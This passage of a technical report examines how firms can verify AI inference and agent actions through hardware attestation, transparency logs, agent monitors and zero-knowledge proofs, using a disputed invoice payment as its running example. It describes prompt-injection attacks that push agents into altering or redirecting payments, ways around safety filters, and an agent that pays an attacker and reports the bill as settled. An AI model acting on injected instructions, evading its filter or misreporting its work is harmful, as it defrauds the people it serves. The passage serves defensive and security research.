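| `attestation_doc_hash` | 32 bytes | A hash of the hardware report | The report itself |
| `enclave_measurements` | Three values of 48 bytes each | Measurements of the machine's software | The same values in the hardware report |
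| `policy_version` | policy-2026.02 | The rules the server was following | Nothing independent |
| `sequence_number` | 1 | The receipt's place in the session | Nothing independent |
| `execution_time_ms` | 77 | Running time in milliseconds | Nothing independent |
| `memory_peak_mb` | 0 | Peak memory in megabytes | Nothing independent |
| `security_mode` | production | Whether this was a real or a test set-up | Nothing independent |

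The sample receipt is only test data. It lists 0 MB of memory, which is impossible for any model run, yet it passes all the draft's basic checks. The signature by itself shows only that the holder of the key stated these values.

To check a receipt, the firm's software verifies the signature, checks that no field is missing, unknown or repeated, and compares the hashes with its own copies. Under the draft, no one may present these checks alone as proof that a TEE was involved. To establish that, the software must also obtain the hardware report, check it as before, confirm that it covers the receipt key, and compare its measurements with those in the receipt. The firm must also insist on the right measurements. On TDX, the required fields cover the platform, but the registers that identify the application are optional, so a vendor could leave them out and still produce a correctly formed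 receipt.

Some gaps remain even when every check succeeds. The hashes identify the input and output but don't prove that the model turned one into the other, so the firm is relying on the measured server code to have run the model on that input. The model hash identifies the files but not the exact calculation, so a server could load the audited 16-bit weights and compress them to 4 bits in memory without changing the hash. The firm would have to find that setting in the server's code or configuration, which is another reason to measure both. The hardware report usually dates from start-up, so it can't show when the model produced a particular answer.

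The format also isn't ready for large models. A receipt covers only the processor's TEE, so the firm has to check the GPU's report separately. In the July version, the reference software completes the full check only on Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU in the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues. On TDX, its receipts refer to one hardware report, but a different one covers the signing key, and under the draft that doesn't count as proof of a TEE.

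### Checking later what ran

A receipt is less convincing to an auditor who checks it a year later. Only the party that chose the nonce can use it to confirm that the receipt was fresh, and the timestamp comes from the vendor's machine. A public transparency log, which anyone can read and the operator can only add to, can supply some of the missing evidence.

Such logs usually store entries in a Merkle tree. The log hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single value, the root, is left. Changing any old entry changes the root. To prove that a receipt is in a log of a million entries, the operator need only supply about 20 hashes, enough to recompute the root from the receipt. Duddu and He use the same structure to save time, so that one hardware signature on a root covers a batch of answers.

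Logs can record software releases as well as receipts. Cohere signs its lists of approved measurements and records the signatures in Rekor, a public log. An auditor with an old hardware report can look up the approved release, rebuild it from source and see what the server was programmed to do. According to *From Models to Services*, Apple also publishes the software images for Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices.

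An operator can still cheat by showing different versions of the log to different people, or by going back to an older version. Readers can catch this by comparing roots or by relying on independent witnesses to compare them. The log can also run in its own TEE, but Shiina and colleagues point out that a vendor could run two properly attested logs, write to one and show customers the other. In their system, the log creates a permanent key inside its TEE, and the attestation of the model's machine includes the log key it uses. Customers later check that the same key signed the records they receive. Their log holds disclosures of users' data instead of inference receipts. Recording each disclosure before it happened added 0.44% to task times on a benchmark for AI agents.

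A log cannot reveal a receipt that the vendor never submitted, so the firm can have its software refuse to pay an invoice until it receives proof that the receipt is in the log. The log's timestamp would then show that the receipt existed before the payment, though not exactly when the model ran.

### What confidential mode costs on current GPUs

Measured slowdowns on Nvidia's previous generation of GPUs varied widely. *From Models to Services* cites a slowdown below 7% for most queries, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* cites a similar slowdown for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one. But Schambach and colleagues, also using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, found that an H200 lost 62.8% of its throughput with one request at a time and 35.0% with 64 at a time.

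*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) helps explain such differences. Asad and Grunseid ran each test with confidential computing on and off, using a server with Intel TDX and eight B200 GPUs from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. In the table, the slowdown is the loss in tokens generated per second or, for training, the extra time per step. "Patched" means the serving software includes changes made for confidential mode.

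| Model | GPUs | Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, unpatched | 1 | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, patched | 1 | 1 to 32 requests, 1,024 tokens in, 256 out | Under 1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, unpatched | 1 | 16 to 64 requests | 1.7–2.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229B), patched | 4 | 32 requests, 1,024 in, 2,048 out | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched | 8 | 32 requests, 1,024 in, 2,048 out | 2.8–3.6% |
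| MiniMax-M2.7, patched | 8 | 32 requests, 1,024 in, 256 out | 14.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched | 8 | 16 requests, 32,768 in, 2,048 out | None measurable |
| Qwen3.5-397B, patched | 8 | 32 requests, about 4,000 in, 256 out | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, patched | 8 | 32 requests, about 32,000 in, 256 out | 1.9% |
| Training a 41B model, 16-bit | 8 | One training step | 13% |
| Training a 41B model, 8-bit | 8 | One training step | 24% |

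The smallest model had the largest slowdown, so size alone is a poor guide. The arithmetic inside the GPU runs at almost full speed, and nearly all the cost comes from communication. Each command from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, which gives a simple estimate:

extra time per step ≈ number of commands × 12 µs

In a test with Qwen3.5-9B, a step took 4.51 milliseconds normally and 6.79 in confidential mode. The 2.28-millisecond difference corresponds to about 185 commands, roughly the number the serving software sends. Software can avoid much of this delay by recording a sequence of commands and sending it as one. In a synthetic test, this cut confidential mode's step time from 2.41 times the normal time to 1.04 times.

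Qwen3-8B slowed down mainly because of a different software problem. The serving program normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. Confidential mode makes the GPU wait for the copy to finish. The patch moves the copying to a separate worker so that the GPU can continue, but as of June 2026 it was not yet standard in the main serving programs. Nemotron's design already rules out this overlap, so the problem barely slowed it.

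Running a model on several GPUs also requires encrypting the traffic between them, which reduces its bandwidth by 10% to 18%. Most of this traffic occurs while the model processes the prompt, so a longer answer spreads the resulting delay over more tokens. This is why the MiniMax slowdown was much smaller at 2,048 output tokens than at 256.

Asad and Grunseid's headline figure of 1% to 3% therefore applies to patched software generating fairly long answers. Their headline range for training, 10% to 13%, excludes the 8-bit run. Most of the multi-GPU figures come from single runs with an error of about two percentage points. The eight-GPU test with 2,048 output tokens gave 4.8% in one run and 1.1% in another, before repeated runs settled at around 3%.

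The invoice agent reads a page or two and writes a short payment instruction, which is close to the workload on which MiniMax lost 14.4%. The vendor could avoid most of that loss by choosing a model that fits on one GPU, since the patched 72-billion-parameter model lost less than 1% on requests of the same length. Restarts would still be slow. Asad and Grunseid did not time start-up, but in one test, confidential mode cut the speed of copying data to a GPU from 51.6 to 3.5 gigabytes per second. At those speeds, loading 150 gigabytes of weights takes 43 seconds instead of 3. The delay matters mainly if the vendor starts a new machine for each customer instead of keeping its machines running.

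## When hardware attestation misleads

A TEE's report can pass all of the firm's checks, and the firm can still be wrong about what happened to its invoices. Between October 2025 and November 2026, this happened in four ways. Researchers forged reports with stolen keys. Attackers got into one server because its protection was off, and into another through a flaw in its software, even though the report had identified that software correctly. A blogger noticed that one service's encryption relied on a key that nothing tied to the attested machine.

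### Forged reports

The firm trusts a hardware report because only a genuine chip should hold the key that signs it. In autumn 2025, research teams bypassed this safeguard with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's processor and memory.

Most of a server's memory lies outside the processor. Intel and AMD processors encrypt the data they store there, but the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone watching the traffic between processor and memory can therefore recognise repeated values and use them to work out secrets, including the keys that sign attestation reports.

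| Attack | Made public | Memory | Equipment cost | Platforms | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | DDR4 | About $50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Changes what the processor reads |
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Intel SGX | Extracts an attestation key |
| TEE.fail | October 28, 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Extracts attestation keys |
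| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Under $200 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Makes the processor accept old data as current |

SGX, Intel's older technology, protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. TEE.fail was the first of these attacks to threaten the machines that run large models, because it works on DDR5, the memory in current cloud servers. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers took keys from fully updated machines. Customers rely on the processor's report to know that a protected machine is controlling the GPU, so the researchers could also use those keys to defeat Nvidia's confidential mode and run AI workloads without protection.

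*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a forged TDX report that passed at Intel's highest trust level, "UpToDate", even though it was full of nonsensical measurements.

A dishonest invoice vendor would need to tamper with only one server to sign reports containing the audited model's hash, the approved software measurements, the firm's nonce and an encryption key chosen by the vendor. The firm's software would accept these reports and send its invoices to an unprotected machine running a cheaper model. All four claims about execution would then fail, and receipts for individual answers would not help, because the key that signs them depends on the same hardware report.

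DDRop works differently, as The Hacker News explains in *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). Intel and AMD left out a guarantee called freshness so that their protection could cover a cloud server's very large memory. Without it, the processor can't tell whether it is reading the latest value or an older one. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access. On TDX, and only in its default memory-protection mode, the researchers read a protected machine's memory and switched the machine into debug mode, then restored the original data so that it showed no sign of tampering. They also overwrote the launch measurement, which lets a machine under the attacker's control pass as a trusted one.

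Intel and AMD both responded to TEE.fail by saying that their products aren't designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, AMD planned no firmware update, and Intel can't fix its memory encryption with an update to the processor's internal code.

Interposers therefore differ from the software flaws that researchers regularly find in TEEs. Unmitigated Risk lists several of these flaws, including a weakness in how AMD processors check updates to their internal code, which Google found in February 2025. Once a chip maker fixes such a flaw, customers can refuse any machine that reports an older version. The machines in the TEE.fail experiments were already up to date, so a version check would have accepted them.

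Customers can still ask where the machine is. On the day TEE.fail was disclosed, Phala (2025), a company that hosts TEEs, said the attack was a reminder that attestation doesn't prove where a workload runs. Each chip's signing key identifies that chip, so a cloud company could publish a list of the chips in its guarded buildings, and the firm could reject reports from any others. The firm would then be trusting the cloud company to keep the list accurate and the buildings secure.

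### A server with its protection off

Phala told customers in that statement that they remained fully protected and did not need to do anything. Its own breach, which came to light in November 2026, did not involve memory chips.

Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that the breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers. The attacker also had to get through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Miller argues that the TEE would have stopped the attack if it had been used properly.

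The case came from Dragos's canary-token campaign, which sent about two million prompts between July and November. The Hacker News reports in *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) that thieves had been copying prompts at three providers. None of the three knew until Dragos told them. OpenRouter then removed all three, and Miller says Phala was apparently one of them. OpenRouter's announcement links to Phala's preliminary incident report, but OpenRouter had not named the removed providers by December 1, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Phala had been receiving 40 to 75 billion tokens a day from OpenRouter, most of its traffic, but received none after November 11.

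The result of a customer's checks would have depended on where the bypass was. If the server was outside the TEE, another Phala machine could still have supplied a genuine report about itself, which would not have covered the machine reading the prompt. If the bypass was a setting that the measurement didn't cover, the report would have matched the approved values exactly. Customers who came through OpenRouter were in a weaker position in either case because they had to rely on someone else to check the TEE.

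Even a working TEE protects a prompt only after the prompt enters it. In the largest of the three thefts, which Dragos does not link to a named provider, the stolen requests included some that the provider had rejected before any model ran. The thief was evidently copying traffic where it first arrived, and a TEE around the model server alone would not have prevented that.

Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already warned Phala that its production traffic was passing through software left in a development bypass mode.

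In a separate incident, an attacker exploited a flaw in Phala's management interface to replace the start-up scripts on other customers' virtual machines with ones that copied out the customers' secrets. Phala said that the attack left the attestation chain unaffected, but the machines still received their secrets after the attacker had replaced the scripts.

### A hole in the attested software

NEAR AI, another host of confidential inference, did have its TEE switched on, but between November 6 and 8, 2026, an attacker broke into one of its servers through a flaw in its serving software, SGLang.

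NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) lists what the attacker reached:

- On November 8, requests as the server processed them, including requests in confidential mode.
- Account details of about 100 users of an older chat product.
- Chat histories, settings and logs from 18 agents on an older system that did not use a TEE.
- Two customers' access keys, which were in log files.

Only the first item is a failure of attested inference, and only that one would matter to the invoice firm. Every value in a report from that server would have been correct. The chip was genuine, its protection was on, and the machine had started with the software NEAR AI had published. But a measurement records what a machine loaded at startup, and the attacker's code arrived later. If the key for signing receipts was on the same server, the attacker might also have been able to sign false receipts.

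NEAR AI's report blames the vulnerability in SGLang, while Miller's account puts more of the responsibility on NEAR AI. SGLang has administrative functions that can run code and are meant to require a password, but NEAR AI's configuration never set one. A bug in NEAR AI's proxy, the program that passes on requests from outside, then let the attacker reach those functions.

Both mistakes were in public code, and outsiders nearly caught them. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, had been reviewing every software release since July. In August it noted that the administrative functions had no password, and in September that only the proxy blocked access to them from the internet. It missed the bug in the proxy and didn't notice that one of the functions could run code. An invoice firm that relied on teemoon's reviews would have had a written warning two months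 before the attack, but with no indication of how serious the problem was.

### A key that nothing tied to the machine

Venice resells confidential inference from NEAR AI and Phala and advertises end-to-end encryption, meaning only the user and the TEE can read a conversation. On November 25, 2026, KTibow, who blogs about resold AI services, publicised a flaw in it.

The user's prompt travels to the TEE encrypted with the machine's attested key. The TEE encrypts its reply with a key that the user supplies. Miller explains that this second key was sent outside the encrypted part of the message and that Venice's server rewrote the field containing it on every request. A Venice employee, or someone who had broken into its servers, could therefore have substituted a different key and read the replies. KTibow added that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction to repeat the whole conversation,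 which would also expose the prompts. Miller gives no evidence that anyone substituted a key.

The hardware report would have been accurate here too, showing the right machine running the right code with the right key for incoming prompts. But the protocol didn't bind the reply key to the user who sent the prompt. Putting the reply key inside the encrypted message would fix that part of the problem.

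Four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's own, had looked at the same code and missed this. Miller's review did find faults in Venice's instructions, which, according to *Is private inference real yet?*, misnamed the encryption protocol, linked to a missing page and taught users none of the standard checks. But a user who had followed perfect instructions would still have been exposed.

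Gaps of this kind are probably common. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* summarises an audit by the security company Trail of Bits, which found 28 issues, eight of them serious. The machines loaded some configuration after taking their measurements, so an operator could have used it to insert code. The system accepted the version number the firmware reported instead of checking AMD's certificate, which undermines efforts to reject unpatched machines. The user's app sent no nonce, so someone who stole a session's keys once could have kept using them with an old report. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers incomplete measurement perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail, because the attacker doesn't have to break any cryptography.

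### Whom a chip can bind

People who favour attestation can reasonably say that the failures at Phala, NEAR AI and Venice have ordinary remedies, such as audits and bug bounties, that hardly anyone has tried yet. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software underneath all three services, from 2025, and of no bug bounty that covers any of the providers. Even so, teemoon found part of NEAR AI's problem months in advance because the code was public, whereas an ordinary inference service would have given outsiders nothing to review.

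Attestation is also already in use at Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil, according to Gloria Z. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere plans to open its full serving software so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak data. These companies sell privacy, so they have a commercial reason to fix what auditors find. On many workloads, the protection slows a model by only a few percent. A zero-knowledge proof would need no trusted chip, but Gloria Z says it would slow the model by several orders of magnitude.

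Interposers matter less if the vendor can't physically reach the server. In a large cloud company's building, with cameras and locked cages, the invoice vendor would have to recruit a technician. The firm's practical alternative to attestation is to trust what the vendor says about privacy, and Dragos found thieves taking requests that customers had marked for zero data retention.

All of this assumes that the people who guard the server have no reason to cheat. A vendor that owns its machines also controls physical access to them. The parts for the DDRop attack cost less than a twentieth of the disputed $4,200 payment. Auditing the software wouldn't help, because the attack can work even if the software is flawless, and the chip makers have said that they don't defend against this kind of attack. The report would still help protect the firm from outside hackers and from employees who can't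 enter the machine room, but it would protect the firm from the vendor little better than a promise would. Before the firm gives much weight to a report, it should find out who can open the server.

Rival states also have to trust the chip maker. Gloria Z explains that anyone who holds the maker's signing key, or can get the maker to certify a new one, can in principle produce valid reports for any software without having the chip. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, so a Chinese inspector who accepted their reports about an American data centre would have to believe that the US government had never obtained such a key. An American inspector in China could trust the chip makers more, but the Chinese government would have physical access to every server and an intelligence service that could exploit that access. Opening the chip factories to an inspector would not remove the need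 for trust, because everyone else would have to trust the inspector.

Even perfect chips would leave some activity unaccounted for. An attestation report covers one virtual machine, and the same server could run a second one that nobody has declared. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, that secretly diverts 1% of them:

100 GPUs × 10¹⁵ operations per second = 10¹⁷ operations per second

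10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

MIRI has proposed a treaty whose strict threshold is 10²⁴ operations. Commercial demand probably won't close this gap, because customers buying private inference don't care what else the data centre is doing. Companies also gain little from securing their products against a foreign intelligence service.

Proposals for verification between states that distrust each other are therefore designed not to depend on a chip that both sides trust. MIRI's network taps and isolated reruns, for example, don't rely on the processors' own reports. A tap is much simpler than a modern processor, so both sides can inspect it more easily. Gloria Z suggests comparing declared work with a building's power use and network traffic, and sending GPUs surprise calculations that they can finish in time only if the declared model is already in memory. Reruns, however, require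 someone to bring the weights to the site.

Gloria Z is more optimistic than this about hardware in the long run, and thinks most of the security flaws in TEEs can be fixed. Open chip designs such as OpenTitan would let rival states examine the same blueprint, and some commercial products already contain open designs. The states would still need to know that the factory had followed the blueprint and that nobody had kept a copy of the keys. Gloria Z thinks the biggest open question is how to trust whoever creates and certifies the keys.

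## Extending attestation from one model call to a whole agent

Suppose the vendor rents servers in a guarded building, and every hardware report from those servers is genuine. The firm can then check which model produced each reply. But the agent makes several model calls to handle one invoice, and between calls it runs tools, reads its notes and may hand work to other agents. Any of these steps can change the payment while the receipt for every model call stays valid.

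A TEE doesn't by itself stop an agent from gaining tools without anyone noticing, like the web browser in Zhou's example. Memory is also a problem, because an account number that an attacker planted last month can become part of today's prompt. The receipt will cover that prompt accurately without showing where the number came from. A sub-agent that reads scanned invoices may run on another company's unprotected machine. Many vendors don't host a model themselves but call a model company's API, which usually comes with no hardware report.

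Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, surveyed the use of TEEs for agents. They found some of the hardware mature enough for targeted use, but no established framework that protects an agent from end to end. Much of the research covers single model calls, and they think it only partly applies to memory, tools and groups of agents. They list attestation across a chain of agents as an open problem.

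### Omega: measuring the agent in layers

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that runs many agents and the model they share inside one confidential virtual machine. AMD processors can divide such a machine into privilege levels. Omega runs a small monitor at the highest level, the software that manages the agents in the middle, and the agents and the model at the lowest, where they can't tamper with the software supervising them.

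Attesting everything for every request would take too long. In tests, it took 8.3 seconds to attest the platform, 15.6 for the model, 1.6 for the agent and about 0.2 for a request's input and output. Omega therefore reuses the measurements that rarely change, which Bodea and colleagues call differential attestation:

1. The user checks the hardware reports for the processor and GPU once, before the first request.
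2. When someone first uses an application, Omega hashes the agent's code, the base model, the adapters (small sets of extra weights that customise a model) and the developer's policy. It keeps these hashes in protected memory.
3. After each request, Omega hashes the input, the user's policy and the result, and returns a report that combines them with the stored hashes.

The policy is a set of rules that Omega checks before passing on any tool call or message to another agent. A rule can limit which tools an agent can use, what values it can pass to them and how many calls it can make, or it can require the user's approval. Omega records each action and decision in an append-only log. It also numbers the entries in an agent's long-term memory, so a cloud operator can't restore an old version unnoticed. If that memory held a supplier's bank account number, this would protect the number from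 outside tampering, but the agent could still save a wrong one.

Bodea and colleagues tried five kinds of attack on agents using the open model GPT OSS 120B. The attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without a policy and never with one. In the payment test, an injected instruction told the agent to increase the amount of any transfer. The policy's defence was to ask the user to confirm, so the zero success rate assumes that the user notices the wrong amount. Blocking attacks also didn't fully restore the agent's usefulness. The agent made the correct tool call for 99% of clean prompts, 71.2% of poisoned prompts without a policy, and 81% of poisoned prompts with one.

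Omega's prototype used AMD SEV-SNP and an Nvidia H100. Policy checks added less than 2.5% to the time of a model request. Excluding the time spent on measurements, each turn took 7% longer than on ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, a lighter way of separating programs. Omega was still 5% to 20% faster than a setup that gives each agent its own confidential virtual machine.

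The prototype also lacked the privilege levels, and the tests ran without the measured start-up that links the hardware to the agent software. Bodea and colleagues estimate that the privilege levels would add at most 0.03% to running time, but nobody has yet shown that the complete design works. The design does not cover physical attacks, side channels (leaks through clues such as timing) or the compromise of a component after its measurement, which is how the attacker got into NEAR AI's server.

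### KNOX: checking every step against a plan

Omega's rules describe what an agent may do in general, while *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) requires a specific plan for each task. *KNOX* is designed for regulators who want to test an agent before its release without seeing the model's weights.

KNOX splits the agent in two. A planner reads only the user's request and writes an ordered list of the expected tool calls, including their parameters. An executor then does the work and reads untrusted material, such as web pages. Before any tool runs, a monitor inside the TEE checks that

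H(proposed call) = H(expected call at this position)

If a malicious web page causes the executor to try to send an email to a different address, the hashes differ and the monitor blocks the call.

The monitor records every call, check and output as a node in a graph. It links the nodes with a chain of hashes:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ seqᵢ ‖ mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the hash of node *i*'s contents and seqᵢ is the node's position in the sequence. Another hash covers the shape of the graph, including which sub-agents the planner started, so nobody can later remove a sub-agent's branch unnoticed. A single hardware report covers the end of the chain and the graph's shape, and therefore every node. Any regulator can recompute the hashes and compare them with the report.

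On Intel TDX with an H100, producing the hardware report took about 4 milliseconds. KNOX added less than 1% to the running time, not counting the slowdown from the TEE itself. The monitor blocked every tool call that departed from the plan and allowed every call that followed it, as expected from an exact comparison.

Other checks were less reliable. KNOX uses a language model to judge whether sharing data complies with privacy law. It missed 18% of violations with one of the three executors tested. Across all three, it wrongly blocked 4% to 10% of lawful disclosures. The monitor also can't observe what a tool does internally. A Linux sandbox limits this, but the hardware report doesn't directly prove that the sandbox was on.

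The tests used simulated tools that returned placeholder responses. Exact matching would be awkward for real invoices. If the firm asks the agent to "pay this week's matching invoices", the planner has to write its list before anyone has opened an invoice, so the list can't include the accounts or amounts. The vendor could instead make a separate plan for each invoice, taking the account and amount from the firm's purchasing records. This would protect the payment as long as those records were correct.

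Duddu and colleagues accept that KNOX may block harmless actions, because a regulator can learn from how often an agent departs from its plan. A firm that needs its agent to pay suppliers would be less willing to accept this.

### Proof-of-guardrail: attesting only the filter

Both systems require most of the vendor's agent to be measured. In the proof-of-guardrail system, the TEE measures only an open-source program containing the safety filter, and the vendor's private agent loads afterwards as a secret input. The program passes the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls through the filter, and each answer comes with a hardware report containing a hash of the request and response. The vendor can keep its prompts secret and change them without changing the measurement.

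Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The agent used GPT-5.1 through an API. Generating a response took 25% to 38% longer than without the TEE, and each hardware report added about 0.1 seconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much, but that was still only 19 cents an hour, up from one cent.

A customer can confirm that the filter ran, but it may still have missed unsafe content. Llama Guard 3, one of the filters, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in a test. A dishonest vendor can also study the public code and search for wording that gets past the filter. In the experiments, Llama Guard ran behind OpenRouter's API, so the hardware report could show that the program had sent text there, but not which model had checked it. Jin and colleagues also warn that an agent able to run commands inside the enclave might bypass the filter. They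 suggest letting vendors load prompts but no executable code.

The invoice firm would get more from this design if the filter were a simple rule, such as having the public program refuse to pay any account missing from a list that the firm had signed. Wording that can fool a language model would not affect this check, because it only compares account numbers.

### VET: a different proof for each part

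VET (verifiable execution traces), the framework from Grigor and colleagues, is the most practical of the four for an agent that relies on other companies' APIs. An Agent Identity Document lists the model and every tool, with the type of proof for each and the information needed to check it. The document's hash identifies the agent. One tool might come with a TEE report and another with a cryptographic proof. The combination is secure only against attackers who can't defeat any of these proofs.

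Grigor and colleagues compare two methods for use with an outside API, neither of which requires changes by the API company. The first is a TEE proxy, a protected program that relays each request and signs a record of the exchange. The proxy sees everything in plain text, so they recommend it for public data. The second is a Web Proof. The vendor and an independent notary jointly operate the encrypted connection to the API so that neither can complete it alone and only the vendor can read it. The notary then signs a commitment to the conversation. The vendor can later reveal the model's reply without revealing its API password.

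In tests by Grigor and colleagues, a short request to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.80 seconds directly, 1.97 through a TEE proxy and 2.46 with a Web Proof. By the 32nd message, the Web Proof took 6.61 seconds, because each request repeats the whole conversation so far. Web Proofs need no special hardware, though running the notary inside an Intel TDX machine added only about 12% to the time. They also built a trading agent that used a TEE proxy for market data and Web Proofs for the model. It took 5.8 seconds per decision, which would be fast enough for paying invoices. The limit on outgoing data could be a bigger problem than speed. The public notary they used allowed only 4 kilobytes per session, compared with 64 for their own, and a long system prompt could use up the 4 kilobytes before the invoice was added.

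A Web Proof protects the firm from its vendor but not from the model company. It shows that a particular API returned a particular reply, but the company could have used different weights or a hidden filter. The firm would need a hardware report or some other proof from the company to check that.

The firm also has to trust the notary. If the vendor controlled the notary, it could sign a conversation that never took place, so the firm should choose the notary or run it. Even with an honest notary, VET doesn't guarantee that a proof is recent or that the firm sees every proof the vendor generates. The vendor could process an invoice five times and submit only the result it preferred.

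### Attesting permissions as well as code

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* points out a limit of attestation in general, which is that even a perfect hardware check doesn't show whether anyone authorised an action. The firm could verify every line of the agent's code and still not know whether the agent was allowed to empty the company's bank account.

Permissions can be written down and hashed too. In the certificates Zhou proposes, the hash of the tool list also covers each tool's code and permissions. If the vendor raises a payment limit, the hash changes and the agent loses access until someone authorises it again. This works less well for closed-source tools, where the hash covers only a public description. The vendor could rewrite such a tool without changing its description.

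Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested a similar idea in a simulation. An agent's identity token lists its approved model and tools, along with a hash of its system prompt, and other organisations can compare these with what the agent reports running. With these checks, the share of model swaps stopped rose from 0% to 100%, and the share of altered system prompts stopped rose from 27% to 100%. The checks made no real difference to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that an agent reads. These attacks failed in 51% of test runs with no defences and 52% with all of them.

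Rules about actions helped only when the system could recognise the action. A rule against processing the same transaction twice stopped only 75% of attempts, because some models left out the transaction number needed to apply it. The invoice agent's payment tool should therefore reject any payment without an invoice number. The system's reports also came from the agent's own host, which could falsify them if compromised. Producing them in a TEE would address that weakness.

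A general permission to make payments is still too broad. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a firm that says a person approves every external email. The agent's log shows that someone clicked "confirm" for one email, but the firm's written policy requires more than a click, and its authorisation server has no approval for that recipient and attachment. An approval for an invoice should likewise name the account, amount and invoice, and come from a system that the agent doesn't control. Zhao notes that a current draft standard requires logs to record the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A log could therefore meet this requirement without showing who was paid.

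Zhao also distinguishes an intact log from a complete one, because an intact log can still be missing actions that nobody recorded. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reduces this risk by running each action only after its record is in the log. The vendor could still make a payment outside that system, so the firm needs a record that the agent doesn't write, such as the bank statement it already has for payments.

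### The evidence for one payment

None of these systems alone supplies everything the firm would want for the disputed $4,200 payment. A full bundle would combine their methods as follows.

| Evidence | Source | What the firm checks |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and GPU reports | The hardware | The chips are genuine, up to date and in an approved building, and the nonce is the firm's own |
| Hash of the weights | The TEE | It matches the audit report |
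| Hashes of the agent's code, system prompt, tools and permissions | The TEE | They match the version that the firm approved |
| Hashes of the supplier notes before and after the run | The TEE | The agent started with the latest notes, and the log explains any changes |
| Log of every model call, tool call and result | The TEE, with one hardware report covering the log | No entry is missing from the chain, and the payment details match |
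| Records of exchanges with outside services | A TEE proxy or notary | The replies came from the named services |
| Approval of this payment | The firm's own approval system | The account, amount and invoice number match |
| Bank statement | The firm's bank | Every payment has a log entry, and every logged payment appears on the statement |

If the model runs behind another company's API, the firm loses the evidence in the second row unless that company supplies its own. Without that, the firm would have only a record of its exchange with the API.

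A fraudster could still get the $4,200. Suppose he breaks into a supplier's email account and sends an invoice with the correct order number and price, plus a note that the supplier has changed banks. Suppliers sometimes change banks, so the agent has permission to update their account details. It saves the fraudster's account number and prepares the payment. A clerk sees a familiar supplier, the right price and a matching order, and approves it.

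Every check in the table would succeed. The audited model ran in the approved code, the log accounts for the change to the supplier notes, and the clerk approved the exact account that received the money. A filter for suspicious instructions might not help either. In an example from *AutoDojo* (2026), a fake bill said only that "the payment destination has been updated". Nothing in it read as a command, so it passed through a filter unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker and reported the bill as settled. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes the same weakness in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, where an attacker who misleads the agent before it signs can obtain a cryptographically valid payment order that the user never intended.

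The firm could stop this particular fraud by requiring independent confirmation of any new account. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes a system in which separate parties check each condition for an action and sign the result. Each signature applies to one request and soon expires. An employee could call the supplier on a number already on file and sign a confirmation, and the payment tool would refuse the new account without it. The firm would have to make a call each time a supplier changed banks, which seems like little extra work.

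That rule wouldn't stop a real supplier from charging for goods it never delivered. The firm could also require a signature from the warehouse, but it has to think of each kind of fraud before it can write a rule against it. *Bounded Agents* likewise states that its design can't prevent a single harmful action within the agent's permissions. Once the firm discovers a fraudulent payment, the log at least lets it trace which invoice introduced the false account and find any other payments to that account.

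## How a zero-knowledge proof of inference works

In the bundle of evidence for the $4,200 payment, only a TEE connects the audited weights to the model's reply. A zero-knowledge proof can establish that connection mathematically, and the firm can check the proof without the weights or special hardware.

### The claim in symbols

Call the vendor's commitment to its weights *c*, the prompt *x* and the reply *y*. The firm knows all three. The vendor claims to know a set of weights *W* for which

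Commit(W) = c and Model(W, x) = y

The vendor is the prover, the party that makes the proof, and the firm is the verifier. The proof system needs three properties.

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true and both sides follow the rules, the firm accepts the proof.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, the firm accepts only with negligible probability, however the vendor cheats.
- **Zero knowledge:** the firm learns nothing about *W* beyond what *c*, *x*, *y* and the truth of the claim already give away.

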